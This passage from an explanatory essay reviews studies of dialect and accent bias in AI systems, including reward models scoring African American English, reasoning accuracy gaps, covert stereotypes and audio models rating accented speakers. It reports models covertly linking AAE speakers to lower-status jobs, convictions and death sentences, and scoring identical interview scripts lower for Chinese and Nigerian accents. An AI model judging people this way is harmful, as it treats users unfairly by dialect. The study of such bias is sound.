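| Machine-translated replies to AAE prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

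The average effect was 0.68 in favour of Mainstream US English with machine-translated texts, but 0.07 in favour of AAE with human-written texts. If reward models penalised AAE itself, the penalty should have appeared in both sets of texts.

The translations probably account for much of the difference. A reward model that gives lower scores to garbled writing of any kind would produce all 17 results in the first row, even with no bias against AAE. There is also some reason to doubt that the translated texts resemble the dialect, because the classifier scored the translated answers at only 0.10 for AAE, below the 0.19 it gave to people's mainstream rewrites of AAE tweets. Tweets and chatbot answers also differ in topic and tone, which may partly explain that gap.

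The direction of translation may matter too. The machine-translated set pairs Mainstream US English originals with AAE translations, while the human-written set pairs AAE originals with Mainstream US English translations. A reward model that scores originals higher than translations would therefore favour Mainstream US English in the first set and AAE in the second. Researchers could check this by having AAE speakers write answers and others translate them into Mainstream US English, and by also doing the reverse.

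The human-written texts also have weaknesses. Tweets are unlike the answers that reward models usually score, and they have no prompt, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt blank. The three models that most favoured AAE were all trained with direct preference optimisation. Their score for a text is how much tuning raised its probability, which may be unreliable for a tweet with no prompt.

Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models gave lower scores to human-written texts that the classifier rated as more like AAE. Nine of the 17 models did, and the other eight gave such texts higher scores. The researchers take this as partial support for the result on translated texts, but such an even split is weak evidence for a general penalty.

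### Rewarding replies in the standard variety

Mire and colleagues tested for steering by pairing each AAE prompt with a reply in AAE and the same reply in Mainstream US English. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream reply higher. The average effect was 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was also in Mainstream US English, so the user's dialect barely changed the effect.

Even a small difference in reward could have a large effect on a tuned model. Suppose that a model, before tuning, replies to AAE prompts in AAE half the time and in Mainstream US English the other half, and that a mainstream reply gets 0.3 more reward. The setting β controls how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its starting point. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a mainstream reply by e³, or about 20, so the model then replies in Mainstream US English about 95 percent of the time.

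But the replies in this test were the same machine translations, so a reward model that gives low scores to phrasing like "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" would do so whatever dialect the prompt is in. The steering result is consistent across models, but it has the same weakness as the first row of the table. Mire and colleagues had no human-written AAE replies to test and did not tune a model on the scores.

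### A preference that changes sign

Yang tested ten other reward models differently, changing the question's dialect but not the answer. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in Mainstream US English and once with it in AAE. Five models gave higher scores after the mainstream question, three after the AAE question, and two showed no clear difference.

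The direction of the difference also depended on the subject. Averaged over the ten models, the same answer scored 0.43 higher when a question about algorithms used mainstream rather than dialect wording, but 0.08 lower in logic and 0.14 lower in planning. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. All these effects are small compared with the spread of the scores.

The reward model's starting point also made a difference. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on a version of Llama 8B that had only been pretrained, and another on the version Meta had tuned to follow instructions. The first scored answers 0.41 higher after mainstream questions, and the second scored them 0.19 higher after AAE questions. A third Ai2 model, built on the tuned version of the much larger Llama 70B, scored answers only 0.03 higher after mainstream questions. Instruction tuning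 therefore does not always push the scores towards AAE.

If a reward model lowers its scores for all answers to a question in AAE by the same amount, that bias probably does not carry over into the chatbot tuned on it, although Yang warns that reward model biases do. Tuning compares answers to the same prompt, so only the differences between their scores matter. Suppose two answers score 2 and 1 after a question in mainstream English, and 1.6 and 0.6 after the same question in AAE. Both scores fall by 0.4, but the difference is still 1, so the exact solution for the tuned model is the same. The bias would matter if a developer used the scores to decide which conversations to keep for training, because fewer conversations in AAE would reach the cut-off.

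In another test, Yang gave the reward models single words and pieces of words as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", generally scored higher than those found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that reward models don't penalise dialect words in themselves and that any penalty depends on context. But some mainstream words may have scored low because, like "Calculate", they are poor answers to the question, not because of their dialect.

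These results support only part of the fifth premise, that preference tuning inherits the imbalance found in speech collections. Reward models judged translated AAE less accurately in all 17 cases, much as speech recognisers consistently make more errors on Black speakers' speech. Which dialect scores higher varies with the model, the task and the source of the text. If a mainstream majority had outvoted AAE speakers, the scores should favour the same dialect nearly everywhere. Inconsistent scores better fit a model that has seen too little AAE to learn anything definite about it.

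### Gaps before and after tuning

Yang also found disadvantages for AAE at stages before any reward model, the first being the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokeniser might have one token for "building" but need three for "buildin'". On average, seven tokenisers used 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE tweets than for their mainstream rewrites, or about seven more for a 100-word message. Texts in Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than Mainstream US English, so a less common dialect does not always need more tokens.

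To test whether tokenisation explained the models' weaker reasoning in AAE, Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four. How a finished model splits up text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the tokeniser could still have affected what the model learned in training.

Pretrained models' average loss per token was 0.56 higher on the AAE versions of the problems than on the Mainstream US English versions, so they gave a typical AAE token only about 57 percent of the probability they gave a typical mainstream one. Yang also randomly deleted 15 percent of the characters from the mainstream texts. This changed the adjustments the texts would cause in training about as much as switching to the AAE versions did, so that measure seems to react to unusual spelling of any kind.

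The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem specific to the dialect. The AAE versions lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while damaged or translated versions of the mainstream problems lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The mainstream problems come from public tests that the models may have seen in training, so any rewording might have made them harder. But translation changes every word and still lowered accuracy less than AAE did, which makes it less likely that rewording alone explains the AAE drop.

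The table shows how often tuned models solved the problems when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Correct, Mainstream US English | Correct, AAE | Difference (points) | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 34% |
| Qwen 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Llama 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 17% |
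| Gemma 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Gemma 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 12% |
| Llama 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 13% |

Every model did worse in African American English (AAE). The three most accurate models lost a typical number of percentage points in accuracy but had the largest relative increases in wrong answers. The newest speech recognisers show a similar pattern.

These figures describe only tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning widened the gap. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after tuning. Mire and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Michael Ryan and colleagues, which found that preference tuning had unequal effects on several dialects of English from around the world. Unequal effects don't necessarily leave anyone worse off. If tuning raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent in American English and from 58 to 70 percent in Nigerian English,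 the gap would grow from 2 to 10 points, but the model would still serve Nigerian users better than before.

### Overt and covert prejudice

A model can interpret a message correctly and still stereotype the person who wrote it. A 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which both Mire and Yang cite, compared overt and covert stereotypes in language models. Overt stereotypes are what the models associate with African Americans when the text mentions race, and covert stereotypes are what they associate with someone who simply writes in AAE.

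The models' overt stereotypes were fairly positive, but their covert ones were more negative than any that experiments have recorded among people. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke, the models were more likely to give speakers of African American English (AAE) less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

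Training on human feedback did not remove the covert prejudice, and it could widen the difference between what models expressed openly and what they associated with the dialect. This may be because raters compare answers to a single prompt. They can easily reject an answer that insults Black people. But if a user writes in AAE and the model suggests applying for work as a cleaner, the rater doesn't see that the same message in Mainstream US English would have led it to suggest a job as a teacher. Each answer may look reasonable alone, so to catch the difference, a developer would have to show raters both versions of the prompt, or measure the difference directly and penalise it.

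Overt prejudice can be stronger than covert prejudice. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models on dialects such as Bavarian, which many Germans associate with rural life. All the models linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in decisions about them. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect did. The two studies' results may differ because developers trained their models to avoid negative statements about Black people but not about Bavarians. The overt tests also differed, since one study named a race and the other named a way of speaking.

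Comparing only AAE and Mainstream US English makes it hard to tell whether a model is reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate the two in a study that won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten models that anyone can download.

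Nigerian Standard English is a prestigious variety whose speakers are mostly Black. If models judged its speakers as favourably as speakers of Standard American English, prestige would explain a bias against AAE better than race would. If they judged its speakers as harshly as speakers of AAE and Pidgin, race would be the more likely explanation. Models could also judge speakers of a variety more harshly because the training data contain less of it.

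Abdullah and Orji asked models about the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. They measured the probability that a model gave to words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "corrupt". They concluded from more than half a million of these scores that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Smith (2026) interviewed both researchers in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. Abdullah said they chose housing partly because telephone experiments in the United States had found that callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income.

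Abdullah argues that ordinary testing will miss this bias because it lies in a model's probabilities and not in its final text. The bias can still cause harm, because a small shift in probability will change some answers when a company screens thousands of applicants, and software that ranks people may use the probabilities directly. The experiment does not measure how often a landlord's software would reject someone as a result. Orji recommends that before releasing a model to the public, organisations test it on the dialects its users speak.

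### Scores for the same script in different accents

Models that take audio directly can detect an accent even when the words are standard. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how such models score job interviews and tests. Everyone read the same script, but Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than they gave American and British ones.

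Because the words were identical, the difference must come from the recordings. An examiner testing spoken English may have good reason to consider pronunciation if it affects how easily people understand the speaker. It is much harder to defend giving a job applicant a lower score for the same answer.

Kim et al. (2026) kept the voice the same as well. They paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people and asked models to judge how well each person spoke. With English recordings, most of the commercial models they tested showed what linguists call reverse linguistic stereotyping, in which a speaker's apparent background changes how a listener hears their speech. Better speech recognition would not fix this, since the recordings were identical. The pattern was different with Korean recordings.

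Accent seems to matter much less when a question has a right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested Voxtral, an audio model from the French company Mistral, on spoken multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged only from 78.75 to 80.5 percent across male and female voices with American, British and Indian accents. Indian accents had the lowest average accuracy, but the highest when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Reversing the options changed accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so answer order mattered more than accent. The Washington study used other models and accents, but together the two studies suggest that a model can understand a speaker and still give them a lower rating.

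Results from other open-ended tests are less consistent. *VIBE* ran a second test on recordings of 24 second-language speakers. Answers again varied most with accent on requests for advice, by an average of 8.25 on its scale. They varied least, by only 1.97, on reviews of candidates, the task closest to a job interview. This does not necessarily contradict the Washington result, because a small difference can still be a disadvantage if it always goes against the same speakers. The models most sensitive to accent on these recordings were mostly the same ones as on another collection, so the sensitivity seems to come from the models rather than from a few unusual voices.

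Whether a gap appears can also depend on how replies are compared. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to judge three audio models' replies to speakers with six accents. When the judge compared two replies at a time, those to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 31.6 percent of comparisons and lost to every other accent. When it picked the best and worst from a set, no accent differed significantly from Mainstream US English. The replies were almost equally polite, and 88 percent of comparisons for respectfulness were ties. If there is a disadvantage, it is in how helpful the replies are, which users would have trouble noticing without seeing the replies other people get.

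Automatic scorers can also penalise accents when developers use them to build synthetic voices. UTMOS predicts how natural a recording will sound to listeners. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) ran it on recordings of Japanese people speaking English. The less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores, although all the speakers were real people. Developers who chose a synthetic voice by this score would tend to reject accented ones. The scores may reflect listeners' judgements, since people might also call a strong accent less natural, and the paper also examines whether they do.

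### What users want from a chatbot

Removing every penalty for AAE would not settle whether a chatbot should copy the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sarah Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that wrote in AAE as less desirable than one that wrote in standard English. They gave the AAE chatbot lower ratings for trustworthiness and for how well it suited its role, among other things.

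People may have several reasons for this. Someone who talks to friends in AAE may expect a bank or a clinic to use Mainstream US English, just as they would expect of its staff. A company's software that adopts the dialect unasked can also seem like mockery or a sales technique. Mire and colleagues mention the risk of cultural appropriation, in which developers use a community's dialect without understanding what it means to its speakers.

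The quality of the imitation may also matter. Deas and colleagues found imitation AAE in web text, and a chatbot that learned from it might well sound false. Low ratings for a poor imitation do not show that people would dislike a more accurate one.

A reward for replying in Mainstream US English is therefore not clearly a mistake, even if the steering that Mire and colleagues measured is real. It also affects the user less than a transcript that changes "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor", because a reply is in the chatbot's own words while a transcript is supposed to contain the speaker's. Mire and colleagues take a harsher view, arguing that the steering shows developers have built these systems around an imagined white speaker and listener.

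Understanding AAE and writing it are separate abilities, and people can want one without the other. A user who asks "When you tryna go to the store?" needs the chatbot to understand "tryna", whichever dialect it replies in. Lower accuracy on AAE is a clearer failure than replying in mainstream English, because nobody benefits from a wrong answer.

An average rating also hides differences between people. Mire and colleagues stress that AAE speakers have varied preferences, and want these speakers to have a say in how such systems use the dialect. If a developer pooled everyone's votes, people who dislike the idea of a chatbot writing in AAE could outvote those who would enjoy it. A simple alternative is to reply in Mainstream US English by default and switch when the user asks, but this works only if the reward model doesn't penalise the switch. If a writer asked for dialogue between two characters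 from Princeville, for example, a reward model that gives AAE lower scores everywhere would favour a draft in which both speak Mainstream US English. The tests so far have used prompts written in AAE, but not prompts that ask for a reply in it.
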